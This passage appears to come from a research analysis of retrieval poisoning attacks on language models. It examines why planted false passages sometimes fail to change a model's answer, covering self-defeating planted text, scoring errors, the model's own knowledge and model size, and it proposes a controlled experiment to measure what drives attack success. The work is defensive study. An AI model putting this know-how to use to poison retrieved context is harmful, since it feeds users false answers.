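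Another planted passage helps the attack when it displaces a genuine passage containing the correct answer, but not when the planted passages contain that answer themselves. Zou and colleagues describe one such case, in which the question asked for the name of the CH3COO− ion. The correct answer was "acetate" and the target answer was "sulfate ion". The planted passage described an imaginary universe in which chemists had renamed the ion, but it also mentioned that the ion is typically known as the acetate ion, and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate". Since one model wrote all the passages for a question, they may well share this flaw.

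The flaw probably explains only part of the 94% ceiling. In the published examples, the passages made with and without retriever access contain the same false claim and differ only in the words added to help retrieval. If that holds throughout, both versions were equally likely to mention the correct answer. But the version made without access succeeded on all 100 HotpotQA questions when it filled the context, so the wording tuned to the retriever must then have caused at least some of the failures.

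Some apparent failures are also scoring errors. One question asked how many seasons the series *From Dusk till Dawn* has. The target answer was "2", and GPT-4 replied that it has "two seasons". The string search recorded this as a failure, and would do so no matter how many passages the attacker added.

The other common explanation is the model's own knowledge. Chen, Zhang and Choi tested their main model on Natural Questions items it had answered correctly, replacing the correct answer in all 100 passages. The model then gave the original answer on only 2.4% of items, the substitute on 64.5% (by exact match), and something else on the rest. A version trained and tested with a single passage gave the original answer on 10.1%. They attribute the difference to retrieval quality, because a model that usually finds the answer in its passages during training learns to rely on them. Memory thus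 seems to matter little when all the passages support a different answer, and more when some still support the remembered one.

Documents may change larger models' answers less. Naphade tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and fitted a curve to the average change in their stated probabilities after being given the documents. The curve falls from 0.18 at 1 billion parameters to about 0.12 at 70 billion. The size of the effect is uncertain because the results vary widely around the curve, and a separate figure he gives for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.007, is far below it. Dahal and Xiong found almost no difference between Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on HotpotQA.

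### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could tell the explanations apart by bypassing the retriever and giving every question a context of the same length, say twenty passages of 100 words. The experimenter would separately choose how many passages are planted and how many genuine ones state the answer, for example from zero to five each, and fill the remaining places with genuine passages on the same subject that don't state an answer. Adding a planted passage would then replace only one of these filler passages.

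The planted share of all passages still varies with the planted count. The experimenter could separate the two by merging the irrelevant passages into fewer, longer ones while keeping the text the same. With two planted passages and eighteen irrelevant ones, merging the irrelevant ones in groups of three leaves eight passages in all. This raises the planted share from 10% to 25% without changing the length or content of the context.

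Three comparisons would then distinguish the main explanations:

| Change to the context | If planted passages are separate chances | If their share of all passages decides | If their share of answer-stating passages decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted and answer-bearing passages both rise from 1 to 3 | success rises | success rises | no change |
| Answer-bearing passages rise from 0 to 5, beside 2 planted ones | no change | no change | success falls |
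| Irrelevant passages are merged, beside 2 planted ones | no change | success rises | no change |

Correct passages reduced success in several studies, which suggests that success will also fall in the middle row. The size of that fall at a constant length is unknown, as are the results for the other two rows.

An experiment could measure redundancy by running every condition twice, once with paraphrases of one planted passage and once with independently written passages. If redundancy matters, the two success rates should be the same with one planted passage and differ more as passages are added. A further run on invented subjects, like those of Schuster and colleagues, would remove the effect of the model's own knowledge. Comparing it with the run on real subjects would show how much that knowledge protects the answer.

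The experimenter would also need to record the outcome for each question at every count, which the published tables omit. A list of the questions on which the attack fails every time would show whether some questions resist it or all questions share a chance of failure. To find out which passage changed an answer, the experimenter would need to remove passages one at a time, because asking the model doesn't work well. In Naphade's test, Llama 3.1 70B correctly named the most influential document on only 26% of questions, compared with 11% for guessing among nine documents.

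Finally, the test would need far more than 100 questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 85% to 90%, it would need about 680 questions for each number of planted passages, if each number is tested on different questions. Using the same questions throughout would reduce this to roughly 280, assuming that 7% of them switch from failure to success and 2% from success to failure.
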